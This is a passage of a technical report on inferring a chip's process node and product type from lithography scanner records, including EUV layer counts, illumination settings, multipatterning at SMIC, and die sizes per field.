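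Designs on the same process can also differ. "Up to 14" presumably means that some products use fewer, for example because they have fewer fine wiring layers. An inspector should treat a count of 12 or 13 as consistent with N5.

### Illumination computed together with the reticle

The count shows how often a fab used EUV, but the inspector needs the illumination settings to judge how fine the patterns were. ASML fits the NXE:3600D with a flexible illumination module for patterns close to the resolution limit. Engineers use software to calculate where the light should go, and the software can change the shapes on the reticle at the same time. Engineers call this source-mask optimisation, where the "source" is the illumination shape and the "mask" is the reticle.

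A reticle can't be just an enlarged copy of the pattern the designer wants, because corners print rounded and the ends of lines print short. Engineers distort the shapes on the reticle to compensate. The right distortion depends on the directions from which the light arrives, and the best directions depend on the shapes, so it makes sense to compute the shapes and directions together.

The software begins by dividing the range of possible directions into a grid of points. Light from different points doesn't interfere, so the total brightness at any place on the wafer is a simple sum:

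brightness = w1 × I1 + w2 × I2 + w3 × I3 + …

Here w1 is the strength of the light from point 1, and I1 is the brightness that the reticle would produce at that place if only point 1 were lit. When the reticle shapes are fixed, every I is fixed too, and the software can solve for the best weights. It can then keep the weights fixed, move the edges of the reticle shapes, recalculate every I, and repeat both steps until the image stops improving. Some programs change the weights and shapes at the same time. In each round, the software compares the predicted edges of the printed pattern with the intended ones, both at the ideal dose and focus and at slightly wrong values, because the settings have to work in a fab, where conditions are not perfect.

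Running this on an entire chip would take far too much computing, so engineers normally use small sample patterns that represent what the design rules allow. Design rules are the foundry's list of permitted shapes and spacings for each layer, so the samples include the tightest pitch, isolated lines, line ends and awkward combinations of these. The resulting illumination suits the layer's rules as a whole. For N5's gates, for example, it would have to work at pitches of both 51 and 57 nm if both libraries were allowed.

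An individual customer's design comes in later. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, describe optical proximity correction, the software that turns a chip design into distorted reticle shapes. Its model depends on the illumination, the resist and the etching process, and engineers normally calibrate it by printing real wafers. The foundry would have to recalibrate the model if it changed the illumination for one customer, so it has good reason to use the same illumination on a given layer for every customer.

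This suggests that a phone chip and an accelerator made on the same process would usually have identical illumination on the same layer, though foundries don't publish enough to confirm it. If so, the illumination is good evidence of the process but almost no evidence of the product. A foundry might make an exception for a very large customer, and the illumination shape would then identify that customer's wafers, but only to an inspector who had already seen it used on a wafer of known origin.

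Computed illumination shapes are harder to interpret than poles but easier to match. If an inspector had the complete set of illumination maps from one wafer that a laboratory had identified as N5, finding the same maps for other wafers would be strong evidence that they were N5 too, and the inspector wouldn't need to convert anything into a pitch. A mismatch would mean much less, because fabs revise their settings.

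Without a reference wafer, the inspector has to rely on sigma, and the two-pole rule from the older machines becomes less precise. *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, says the current illuminator design has to fill at least 20 percent of the lens opening with light. If two round poles shared that area, each would cover 10 percent of the opening and have a radius of about 0.32 in units of sigma, since 0.32² is about 0.10. Engineers can make the poles narrower in the direction that matters, but they are still far from being points.

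### Doses that overlap

EUV doses ought to rise as patterns shrink, because of counting statistics. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre, and the resist absorbs only some of them. Random variation in the number absorbed leaves some holes too small or unopened. A hole with a 30 percent smaller diameter has about half the area, so the fab would have to double the dose to give it the same number of photons.

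Forecasts differ on how much of this increase fabs would accept. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports an older forecast of 40 mJ/cm² at 7 nm, 60 at 5 nm and 120 at 3 nm. Neisser and Levinson (2020), in *Projecting EUV photo-speeds for future logic nodes*, allow for better resists and project a rise of just over 30 percent per node. If the dose starts at the same 40 mJ/cm² at 7 nm and rises 30 percent per node, it reaches 52 at 5 nm and 68 at 3 nm, where the older forecast is nearly twice as high.

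Foundries don't appear to publish the doses they use in production. The figures that are available for particular kinds of layer come from experiments and models:

| Pattern | Resist | Dose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact holes, 16 nm half-pitch, optics like a standard EUV scanner | organic | 63 mJ/cm² | experiment |
| The same holes, optics like High-NA | organic | 57.5 mJ/cm² | experiment |
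| Metal lines | organic | 63 mJ/cm² | roadmap |
| Metal lines | metal-oxide | 35–45 mJ/cm² | roadmap |
| 30 nm vias | organic | above about 35 mJ/cm² | model |

The last row is from SemiWiki, in whose model the dose rises quickly as vias get smaller. The others are from van Schoot and colleagues. In their roadmap, changing from organic to metal-oxide resist cuts the dose by 29 to 44 percent, a bigger difference than a generation makes in Neisser and Levinson's projection. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* reports that metal-oxide resist responded 15 to 20 percent faster when researchers raised the oxygen level during the bake from 21 to 50 percent.

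A dose of 60 mJ/cm² could therefore belong to a 5 nm via layer, a 3 nm wiring layer or a test of a slow resist. The 30 mJ/cm² on ASML's product pages is the dose at which ASML quotes the machine's speed, so an inspector can't infer much from it either.

Dose may be more useful for detecting false log entries. Maas and colleagues give the NXE:3600D's specified speed as 160 wafers an hour, or 22.5 seconds per wafer, at 30 mJ/cm² with 96 fields on each wafer. At a given source power, a higher dose takes longer to deliver. If a log recorded a high dose but the timestamps left too little time to deliver it, at least one of them would be wrong. An exposure that took longer than the dose required could have many innocent explanations.

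### Working back from one wafer

Both sigma rules from the stepper also work for EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33. The table applies them to the tightest metal pitch of each process. The third column gives the position where an engineer would put two narrow poles, and the last gives the lowest outer sigma that could form an image in a single exposure. These values are calculated and don't account for the EUV reticle being a mirror lit at an angle, which shifts the best positions somewhat.

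| Process | Tightest metal pitch | Two-pole sigma | Lowest possible outer sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| N6 | 40 nm | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| N5 | 28 nm | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| N3E | 23 nm | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 2 nm roadmap | 22 nm | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Suppose an inspector at a TSMC fab has complete records for one finished wafer. NXE:3600D scanners exposed it using 14 different EUV reticles. The highest sigma was on a wiring layer, where the illumination had two poles centred at 0.73.

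The machine model rules out very little, since the 3600D could also print an easier 7 nm layer and, with enough exposures, probably 2 nm layers.

The strongest evidence for a 5 nm-class process is the count of fourteen EUV layers. A 7 nm process with EUV has four or five, and the estimate for N3E is nineteen. The sigma of 0.73 implies a pitch of about 28 nm, which matches N5's tightest wiring. The pitch would be weak evidence on its own, because a 3 nm chip also has some wiring layers with relaxed pitches. The inspector therefore needs to check that no other EUV layer was finer.

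If no EUV exposure on the wafer had any light beyond a sigma of 0.78, the fab can't have printed 23 nm lines in one exposure, which rules out N3E regardless of the count. In practice the poles are wide, so a real 5 nm layer might well have some light beyond that limit. The limit then excludes nothing, and the inspector has to rely on the count. Ruling out N3B requires the count in either case, because N3B splits some layers between two EUV exposures, each of which can have a relaxed pitch. Excluding both nodes leaves the N5 family, with fairly high confidence if the records are complete.

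Now suppose the wafer had 20 EUV reticles and a highest two-pole sigma of 0.90. This is either N3 or N2, and the scanner records probably can't separate them, because the two sigma values in the table are only 0.04 apart, much less than the width of a pole. An NXE:3800E would slightly favour N2, because ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page markets the machine for 2 nm logic, but a fab could use it for 3 nm too. Records from other machines would help more. N2 is TSMC's first process with gates that wrap all the way around stacked sheets of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. A fab has to grow that stack as a series of thin films before patterning it, so the deposition records should look quite different from N3's.

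A wafer with only five EUV exposures could be N6 or N7+ logic, but it could also be DRAM, for which Dassen gives five as the 2025 average. The inspector would have to establish that the wafer was logic before using the count to find its node.

### Half-nodes and other foundries

Some variants of a process are very easy to tell apart and others are nearly impossible, and their names don't indicate which. N7 and N6 are so similar that a customer can move a design from one to the other, but any EUV exposure rules out N7. N3B and N3E have similar names, but WikiChip Fuse says their design rules are completely different, and their estimated EUV counts differ by six.

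N5 and N4 are hard to tell apart. TSMC says that N4 and its faster version, N4P, are compatible with the 5 nm design rules. Silicon Matter estimates 14 or 15 EUV layers for N5 and 14 to 16 for N4. TechRadar reported in 2020 that N4 would need fewer masks in total than N5, but Silicon Matter estimates slightly more layers. An inspector would do best to treat N5 and N4 as one group, which loses little for most purposes because accelerators are made on both.

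Other foundries' processes need separate reference figures. WikiChip lists Samsung's 5 nm process with a gate pitch of 54 or 60 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. The gate pitches are the same as in Samsung's 7 nm process. With two poles, a 36 nm pitch needs a sigma of only 0.57. An inspector who used TSMC's figures might therefore take a Samsung "5 nm" wafer for something older, and its dimensions would partly justify that reading.

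Counts of EUV exposures can mislead in both directions for Intel's processes. Angstronomics says that Intel 4 has a wider metal pitch and fewer EUV layers than N5, but calculates that its high-performance library fits about 123 million transistors per square millimetre, a third more than N5's equivalent. Intel achieved this partly by arranging the transistors more tightly, which an exposure count would not reveal. Patel and Koch report that one Intel metal layer, which they think was probably from 18A, Intel's 2 nm-class process, took three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps. Such a process can have a higher exposure count than a rival's without having finer wires.

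This problem is manageable for an inspector, who usually knows which company runs the fab. It is more serious for anyone who receives records without knowing their source, or who wants to set one threshold for every manufacturer.

### When no single log is complete

The worked example assumed that someone had gathered all the records for the wafer. A fab uses both DUV and EUV machines, and it can also spread the EUV layers over several scanners. Patel and Koch explain that ASML's machines match each other closely enough for chipmakers to mix them, and that chipmakers might otherwise have to keep critical layers on one tool. Raaijmakers reports that logic manufacturers asked ASML for even better matching between DUV and EUV machines.

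The inspector has to join the logs by wafer identifier, or by batch if the scanner records nothing finer, to reassemble a wafer's history. A missing log lowers the count of EUV exposures, which makes the wafer look less advanced than it is. Suppose a fab hands over the records of only 70 percent of its EUV scanners, and normally sends each batch to whichever machine is free. A 3 nm wafer with 19 EUV exposures would have about 13 in the available logs, the number expected for a 5 nm wafer.

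The inspector can fill these gaps by looking at more batches of the same product, which are recognisable because they share most of their reticles. Each batch will have different gaps, so a layer missing from one will probably appear in another. With five batches, the chance that a particular layer went to an undisclosed scanner every time is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, so the combined list of reticles should be close to the full 19.

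A fab that wanted to deceive the inspector could send the same five layers to the undisclosed scanners every time, and those layers would stay missing from the logs however many batches the inspector examined. Alignment might still reveal the deception, because the recipe for a disclosed layer could refer to alignment marks that no disclosed exposure had printed. The fab could avoid that by aligning the disclosed layers only to one another, but it would have to plan the whole process around the deception. EUV scanners are also very large and few, so it is practical for inspectors to count the machines on the floor and check that they have a log from each.

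## SMIC's 7 nm chips, made without EUV

The number of EUV exposures was the best clue to the node of a TSMC wafer, but it doesn't help with wafers from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC has no EUV scanners because the Netherlands has banned their export to China since 2019. It prints its most advanced chips on immersion scanners, which it can also use for much older 28 nm designs.

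The rest of the equipment is just as ambiguous. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, note that most deposition and etching machines for 7 nm could plausibly be used on a 28 nm line too. They add that TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion model, to bring its 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month. An inspector who finds that model in a fab therefore learns very little about what the fab makes.

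### What laboratories found in finished chips

Outside laboratories discovered what SMIC could make by buying products and cutting open the chips. The first such chip was a 19.3 mm² cryptocurrency-mining processor sold by MinerVa. MinerVa said production had begun in July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. Outsiders identified the process about a year later.

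The teardown company TechInsights classed SMIC's N+1 process as 7 nm. *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* (Clarke) explains that the company based this on the size of the standard cells, the blocks in a designer's library. The classification wasn't obvious from the pitches. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) reports that the gates and the second layer of wires had the same pitches as in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that the fins were further apart.

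Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the number of wires that fit across it. SMIC's cells were 6 tracks high, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10 nm process, so at the same wire pitch they were 27 percent shorter. SMIC also saved width by leaving a narrower break between neighbouring cells. Jones estimates the resulting density at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Most of the gain over 10 nm therefore came from the layout. The layout is in the reticle's pattern, so an inspector wouldn't find it in the scanner's settings.

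In 2023, TechInsights identified an improved version, N+2, in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. The chip's features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and larger than those of 5 nm processes. SMIC has also used these processes for AI accelerators. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main die for Huawei's Ascend accelerators on N+2 and its successor, N+3.

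N+3 is the latest SMIC process that laboratories have found in a product, Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut thin slices in two directions through this chip and through a budget phone processor made on TSMC's N6, then measured the slices with an electron microscope. The table gives their main measurements, with N+2 values calculated from the percentage changes they report. M0 is the lowest layer of wires, M1 is the next one up, and so on.

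| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | no figure | about 32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | no figure | 113 | 108 |

N+3 is slightly denser than N6, which uses EUV, but about 18 percent less dense than the level Ahmad and Wagner give for TSMC's N5. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* likewise finds it significantly less scaled than commercial 5 nm processes. Yet its tightest metal pitch is smaller than the 36 nm that Intel ships in 18A, a 2 nm-class process. An inspector who ranked these processes by metal pitch would therefore put SMIC ahead of Intel, even though pitch looked like the better guide to the node on the industry roadmaps.

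SMIC may not be China's only 7 nm-class manufacturer for long. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online) cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, can now make such chips and expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Teardowns and scanner records each provide evidence that the other lacks. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* says a finished chip shows the size and shape of its features but not which machines made them. Ahmad and Wagner could tell which wires the fab had probably made by halving the pitch and which by quartering it, but they didn't attribute any layer to EUV or DUV. An exposure log would show which type of scanner exposed each layer.

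### Dividing a pattern

A fab can make wires at a 40 nm pitch, about half the smallest pitch one immersion exposure can print, by dividing them between two reticles. It prints every second line with the first reticle, at an 80 nm pitch, and etches those lines into a durable film called a hard mask. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the remaining lines with the second reticle, and etches them into the same film. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch.

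Closely spaced lines can be printed without EUV in two sets, but any misalignment between the sets, called overlay error, makes the gaps uneven. If the lines and gaps are each meant to be 20 nm wide and the second set lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning, the film-and-etch method, avoids this by printing only one set of lines, again at an 80 nm pitch. The fab etches the lines into a film and trims them to a width of 20 nm. It then covers these temporary lines, called mandrels, and the floor between them with a second film 20 nm thick. Etching straight downward removes this film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the mandrels. The fab then dissolves the mandrels, leaving strips called spacers that are 20 nm wide and have a pitch of 40 nm. The positions of the spacers depend on the mandrels and the thickness of the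 film, so there is no second exposure to misalign.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning does this twice. Jones (2018) gives a fin pitch of 29 to 30 nm for 7 nm foundry processes and lists quadruple patterning as the method. For a final pitch of 30 nm, with lines and gaps of equal width, the steps are:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 120 nm, and the fab etches them into mandrels 45 nm wide.
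2. The fab deposits a 15 nm film and etches it back, which leaves a spacer on each side of every mandrel.
3. It removes the mandrels, leaving lines 15 nm wide at a pitch of 60 nm.
4. It uses these lines as new mandrels, deposits another 15 nm film, and etches that back too.
5. It removes the second mandrels, leaving lines 15 nm wide at a pitch of 30 nm.
6. It etches this pattern into the silicon to make the fins.

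The widths follow from the geometry, and those in a real process would differ a little. Only the first step uses the scanner, so the scanner's records do not include the deposition and etching that reduce 120 nm to 30 nm.

N+3 is a real example with slightly different dimensions. In the processor cores of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found fins about 32 nm apart, but with wider gaps alternating between 78 and 88 nm. Mandrels at two pitches, 120 and 110 nm, could have produced this spacing. The fins in the chip's memory cells suggested a simpler explanation, in which SMIC prints one regular set of lines across the whole die at a 128 nm pitch and quadruples them.

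### Why the finest layers look coarse

An immersion exposure at a 120 nm pitch has a k1 of 0.42, far above the practical minimum of about 0.28, and the two-pole rule gives a sigma of 0.60. These settings give no sign of an advanced chip.

The table compares several layers of N+3 with the wiring of a 28 nm chip. The N+3 pitches and patterning methods come from Ahmad and Wagner, except the gate patterning method, which Jones lists for other 7 nm foundry processes. The 28 nm pitch comes from a roadmap in *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* by van den Brink (2014), then ASML's president. The last two columns are calculated for an aperture of 1.35.

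| Layer | Final pitch | Pitch at the scanner | k1 | Two-pole sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 fins | 32 nm | 128 nm | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| N+3 M0 | 32.5 nm | 130 nm | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| N+3 gates | 57 nm | 114 nm | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| N+3 M2 | 40 nm | 80 nm | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| N+3 M4 | 80 nm | 80 nm | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 28 nm wiring | 90 nm | 90 nm | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The two finest layers are the easiest for the scanner to print, easier than the wiring of a 28 nm chip. M2 and M4 need the same scanner settings, although one ends up with half the pitch of the other. N+3 also has four upper metal layers, M7 to M10, with a final pitch of 128 nm. The scanner therefore prints lines at a 128 nm pitch at least five times on one wafer, once for some of the smallest features and four times for ordinary wiring.

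A fab might not need an immersion scanner for such a layer. A dry 193 nm scanner, which has air instead of water under the lens, can have a numerical aperture of 0.93. Printing a 120 nm pitch with it would mean working at a k1 of 0.29, which is difficult but possible. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* makes a similar calculation for 40 nm wires and finds that a dry scanner could print the mandrels comfortably, with a k1 of 0.385. An inspector who collected only the immersion logs could therefore miss the exposure.

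The mandrel exposure might still stand out for its dose and focus corrections. Dose and focus help set the width of a mandrel, and an error in that width makes the gaps uneven, which engineers call pitch walking. If the mandrels in the 30 nm example came out 3 nm too wide, the gaps on either side of them would be 18 and 12 nm instead of 15 each. A fab therefore has reason to correct dose and focus more carefully than a 120 nm pitch would normally require. Elaborate field-by-field dose corrections on an apparently easy layer would justify a closer look, though nobody seems to have checked whether fabs' records differ in this way.

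Timing could provide another hint. The delay after a mandrel exposure should be longer than average because the wafer goes through extra rounds of deposition and etching before it returns to a scanner. But queue times in a fab vary so much that the difference would show up only across many batches, if at all.

### Cuts and blocks

Spacers form a ring around each mandrel because the film coats its ends as well as its sides. The fab has to cut these rings open and break long parallel lines into the short pieces that make up a circuit. To do this, it exposes the layer again with a cut reticle, which opens small windows where the fab will remove a line, or a block reticle, which covers places the fab doesn't want to etch. When two cuts are too close together to print in one exposure, the fab needs another reticle.

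These exposures appear in the log and should look different from the mandrel exposure, because small windows need settings closer to those for contact holes than to those for lines. The evidence for self-aligned patterning is one reticle with settings suited to lines, followed by two or more with settings suited to holes, all on the same layer. Litho-etch-litho-etch should appear as two exposures with settings suited to lines.

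An analysis on the SemiWiki forum estimates how many exposures SMIC uses for the lowest wires. The estimate is based on the size and spacing of the breaks in the wires, as seen in images of the chips.

| Layer | 14 nm | N+1 and N+2 | N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | no such layer | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| M1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| M2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| M3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 14 or 15 |

According to this analysis, M0 and M1 in N+2 each take one mandrel exposure and three cuts. For M2 and M3, the fab prints two sets of lines with two reticles, as in litho-etch-litho-etch, but puts a spacer around the first set so that the second can't touch it. A single cut reticle then makes the smallest breaks in the lines.

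If these estimates are right, the number of exposures clearly distinguishes 14 nm from 7 nm but barely distinguishes N+2 from N+3. SMIC changed from double to quadruple patterning to reduce the M0 pitch by 19 percent, which may have added no exposures. The mandrel exposure would look easier, because its pitch increased from 80 to 130 nm.

Two teardowns of N+3 have not settled how SMIC patterned M1. Ahmad and Wagner think that SMIC doubled the lines, and the forum's author thinks that it quadrupled them. Doubling would need a scanner pitch of 76 nm and a sigma of about 0.94, whereas quadrupling would need 152 nm and about 0.47, so one line of the recipe could settle the question.

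The number of cuts can also fall as a process matures. If a fab makes neighbouring lines from materials that respond to different etching chemicals, a window can safely overlap a line the fab wants to keep. The windows can then be larger, so the fab needs fewer reticles. In the forum's example, this reduces four cut reticles to two. Improvements in chemistry could therefore make a wafer look less advanced to someone counting exposures.

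In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred describes a patent application that SMIC first filed in China in October 2024. The proposed method aims for a minimum pitch of 24 nm, close to that of the tightest wires in TSMC's 3 nm process, and uses one mandrel reticle and up to four others. The same reticles also make looser lines elsewhere on the chip without extra exposures. The application doesn't show that SMIC can manufacture such a layer. If SMIC did make one, the scanner would print the mandrels at a 96 nm pitch, and the log would contain up to five exposures, the same as the higher estimate for M0 today.

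### Counting immersion passes

The most direct published comparison between nodes is in van den Brink's slides. It was a forecast for 10 and 7 nm, because neither node was in production in 2014.

| Node | Lithography steps | Overlay measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 | 7 |
| 20 nm | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10 nm | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7 nm, immersion only | 34 | 59–65 |
| 7 nm, with EUV | 9 | 12 |

These numbers can't cover every layer on the wafer, since even a 28 nm chip has far more than six. The labels on the slide sort the 34 steps at 7 nm into seven groups, the largest with nine exposures, so the count seems to include only the most difficult layers.

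The slides don't have a column for 14 nm. ASML's roadmap gives the 14 nm and 20 nm nodes the same metal pitch of 64 nm, so wiring at 14 nm should need about as many exposures as at 20 nm. The fins would add a few more, which suggests a number somewhat above eight. The large increase comes between 14 and 10 nm.

The forecast probably overstates the difference between 10 and 7 nm. It assumed a 32 nm metal pitch at 7 nm, but foundries' actual 7 nm processes have a pitch of about 40 nm. SMIC's first version had an even wider pitch, and its true count on these layers could easily fall between 23 and 34.

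Counts for a whole wafer vary widely because sources include different things. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. The American Enterprise Institute says a modern 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. A SemiWiki summary of ASML investor slides lists 54 immersion exposures at 7 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* quotes an industry executive who recalls over 100 masks in some cases before EUV arrived.

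The estimates agree better on how many exposures EUV saves. Jones estimates that 9 EUV layers replace 23 DUV layers, and Silicon Matter estimates that 4 or 5 replace 10 to 12. Both imply roughly 2.5 DUV exposures per EUV exposure. A fab without EUV can't avoid these extra exposures, and its scanners record all of them.

An inspector could use this even without reading a recipe. Patel and colleagues suppose that 15 immersion scanners each expose 165 wafer layers an hour. Running continuously, the scanners would make about 1.8 million passes in a 30-day month, enough to give 30,000 wafers 60 passes each. If the fab declared 30,000 wafers of 28 nm chips, and each needed ten immersion passes, those wafers would account for 300,000 passes, and the fab would have to explain the other 1.5 million or so.

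The inspector needs the number of passes for each wafer, because an average can hide a small advanced line. If 27,000 of the wafers really were 28 nm, with ten passes each, and 3,000 were 7 nm, with 40 each, the average would be 13, which the fab could attribute to rework and test wafers.

### Alignment and routing

Extra exposures must line up with one another as well as with the layers below. In van den Brink's figures, overlay measurements per exposure rise from about 1.2 at 28 nm to nearly 2 at 7 nm without EUV.

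The scanner logs don't normally contain the results, but they might show how the fab achieved the accuracy it needed. Graphien explains that fabs normally send wafers to any machine in a matched set, which almost doubles the overlay error compared with keeping each wafer on one machine. For a few difficult layers, a fab could always return a wafer to the same scanner, despite the inconvenience. It could also run the scanner more slowly and measure more alignment marks.

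Routing of this kind would be easy to recognise. If a fab chose at random among ten suitable scanners for each exposure, the chance of all four exposures of a layer using the same one would be 1 in 1,000. Seeing this in batch after batch would show that the fab cared a great deal about overlay on that layer. The reason might be a 7 nm process or a customer with unusual requirements, so the pattern is only supporting evidence for 7 nm.

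The absence of unusual routing would be weaker evidence, because a fab could make the finest lines on the wafer without it. Self-aligned patterning fixes the positions of the lines without a second exposure, and Graphien points out that some self-aligned methods make tight overlay control unnecessary.

### One wafer's complete history

Any single recipe from a 7 nm wafer could plausibly belong to an older process. The mandrel exposure for the fins looks like mid-level wiring, a cut looks like a contact layer, and M4 is ordinary wiring, not much finer than a 28 nm chip's. Inferring the 7 nm node depends on finding that the same wafer went through all of these exposures, with three or four reticles on each of its lowest metal layers.

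That requires records from many machines over a long period. According to the industry association SEMI, wafers travel in carriers of 25 and spend about four months in a large fab, which can have more than 5,000 machines. If a 7 nm wafer has 40 critical exposures in 120 days, it averages one every three days, so a week of complete scanner logs would contain only two or three from any particular wafer.

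The inspector therefore needs at least four months of logs, joined by wafer or batch identifier as before, and then has to decide which exposures belong to the same layer. The layer names in the recipes should help if the fab hasn't changed them. Otherwise the inspector can check which earlier alignment marks each exposure used, since the cuts for a set of wires have to line up with the same mandrels.

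A reference chip would make the interpretation much more reliable. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks for N+3 and the patterning method at each layer, using only the finished product. An inspector could compare a wafer's joined history with that list, layer by layer. The comparison should use the lower layers because, as Ahmad and Wagner note, the upper wiring varies so much between designs that two phone processors made on the same process can have very different stacks.

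Records from the fab's production system, which normally tracks each batch through every machine, would fill the remaining gap. If they listed two rounds of spacer deposition and etching after an exposure, with no other exposure in between, the inspector would know that the fab had quadrupled the lines. The inspector could then divide the scanner pitch by four to get the final pitch.

Missing records are a bigger problem here than with EUV. Without the records of M0's three cuts, the layer would appear to have one undemanding exposure, typical of a much older chip. DUV machines are also harder to keep track of than EUV scanners because there are so many of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC alone had over a hundred.

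### Confusion with 10 and 14 nm

Even a complete exposure history may not distinguish SMIC's 7 nm process from another company's 10 nm process. The first SMIC process had the same gate and metal pitches as TSMC's 10 nm, so the illumination settings could match. The number of exposures per layer could match too. eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* reports van den Brink's view that most critical layers at 10 nm would need three or four exposures, the same range as for the hardest layers at 7 nm. The processes differ mainly in cell height, which the scanner records don't contain. An inspector without a finished chip or access to the reticles should report "10 or 7 nm".

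A 14 nm chip is easier to distinguish from a 7 nm chip than from a 20 nm one. Each of its lowest metal layers takes two exposures, compared with three or four at 7 nm. But a 20 nm chip with flat transistors has the same metal pitch as a 14 nm chip with fins, and probably similar wiring exposures. US export rules treat these two differently, so the distinction can matter a great deal. The first few layers are likely to provide the most useful evidence, because a fab making fins has to print evenly spaced parallel lines and then cut them, while a fab making flat transistors can print their outlines directly.

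## Large dies and small ones: accelerators, gaming chips and phone chips

SMIC and TSMC each make phone processors and accelerators on the same processes, so the process node alone doesn't identify the product. The next clue is the arrangement of dies in each field. Some accelerators are about as large as a scanner can print, while phone processors are much smaller.

### From cell size to die size

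According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, an immersion scanner has the same maximum field as a standard EUV machine, so a fab can keep the same layout for every layer of a wafer. The field measures 26 × 33 mm, which limits a die printed in a single exposure to 858 mm².

The cell size in a recipe includes the streets between dies. If a cell has several equal dies across it:

die width = cell width / number of dies across − street width

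The same formula gives the die's length. Suppose a fab makes phone processors 10 mm square, with streets 0.1 mm wide. Each die takes up 10.1 mm, so two fit across the field and three fit along it, in a cell of 20.2 by 30.3 mm. An inspector who knows the number of dies can work back to 10 by 10 mm. Without that number, several answers fit the same cell:

| Dies in the cell | Size of each die | Area of each die |
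|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 × 30.2 mm | 607 mm² |
| 2 (1 across, 2 along) | 20.1 × 15.05 mm | 303 mm² |
| 4 (2 across, 2 along) | 10.0 × 15.05 mm | 151 mm² |
| 6 (2 across, 3 along) | 10.0 × 10.0 mm | 100 mm² |

If the cell holds one die, that die has almost exactly the area of the AD102, the 608.5 mm² processor in Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. A cell of this size could therefore hold six phone chips or one very large graphics chip. The recipe may not show which, because its die count can be missing or wrong.

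Whether a scanner exposes partial fields at the wafer's edge can hint at how many dies each field holds. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* bases the machine's speed on 96 exposures per wafer at the maximum field size (which it calls the "die size", although a field can hold several dies). By calculation, a grid centred on a 300 mm wafer has room for only 64 whole fields, so about 32 of the 96 exposures would run over the edge. With one die per field, those 32 exposures would produce no working chips and the fab could save time by skipping them, but with six dies per field, many of the partial fields would still contain whole dies.

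A log without partial fields is therefore some evidence of one die per field, but finding them proves little, since a fab may print them anyway to keep etching and polishing uniform near the wafer's edge.

The scanner's height measurements might reveal the number of dies per field more directly. Scanners map the wafer's surface to keep each field in focus. Polishing removes material at slightly different rates from dense and sparse patterns, so a field of six identical dies should show the same relief six times. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way to count dies. Large graphics chips would complicate the count because they also contain repeated blocks. Nvidia's GB202 gaming chip, for example, has 12 identical clusters of processors.

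A wafer prober, which tests chips before they are cut apart, has to step from one die to the next. It must be set to the true die size, so its settings are better evidence than a die count typed into a scanner recipe.

### Dies of known size

The table compares ten real dies and one invented one. Five of the real dies are made on TSMC's 4N process, a version of the 5 nm family customised for Nvidia. Nvidia gives the areas of the H100 and the older A100 in its paper on the H100, and those of its gaming chips in a later paper. The last two columns are calculated without allowing for the streets between dies.

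| Die | Use | Process | Area | Most per field, by area | Number per field if square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | accelerator | TSMC N7 | 826 mm² | 1 | does not fit |
| H100 | accelerator | TSMC 4N | 814 mm² | 1 | does not fit |
| Rubin (each of two dies) | accelerator | 3 nm class | about 800 mm² | 1 | does not fit |
| GB202 | gaming and professional cards | TSMC 4N | 750 mm² | 1 | does not fit |
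| AD102 | gaming card | TSMC 4N | 608.5 mm² | 1 | 1 |
| GB203 | gaming card | TSMC 4N | 378 mm² | 2 | 1 |
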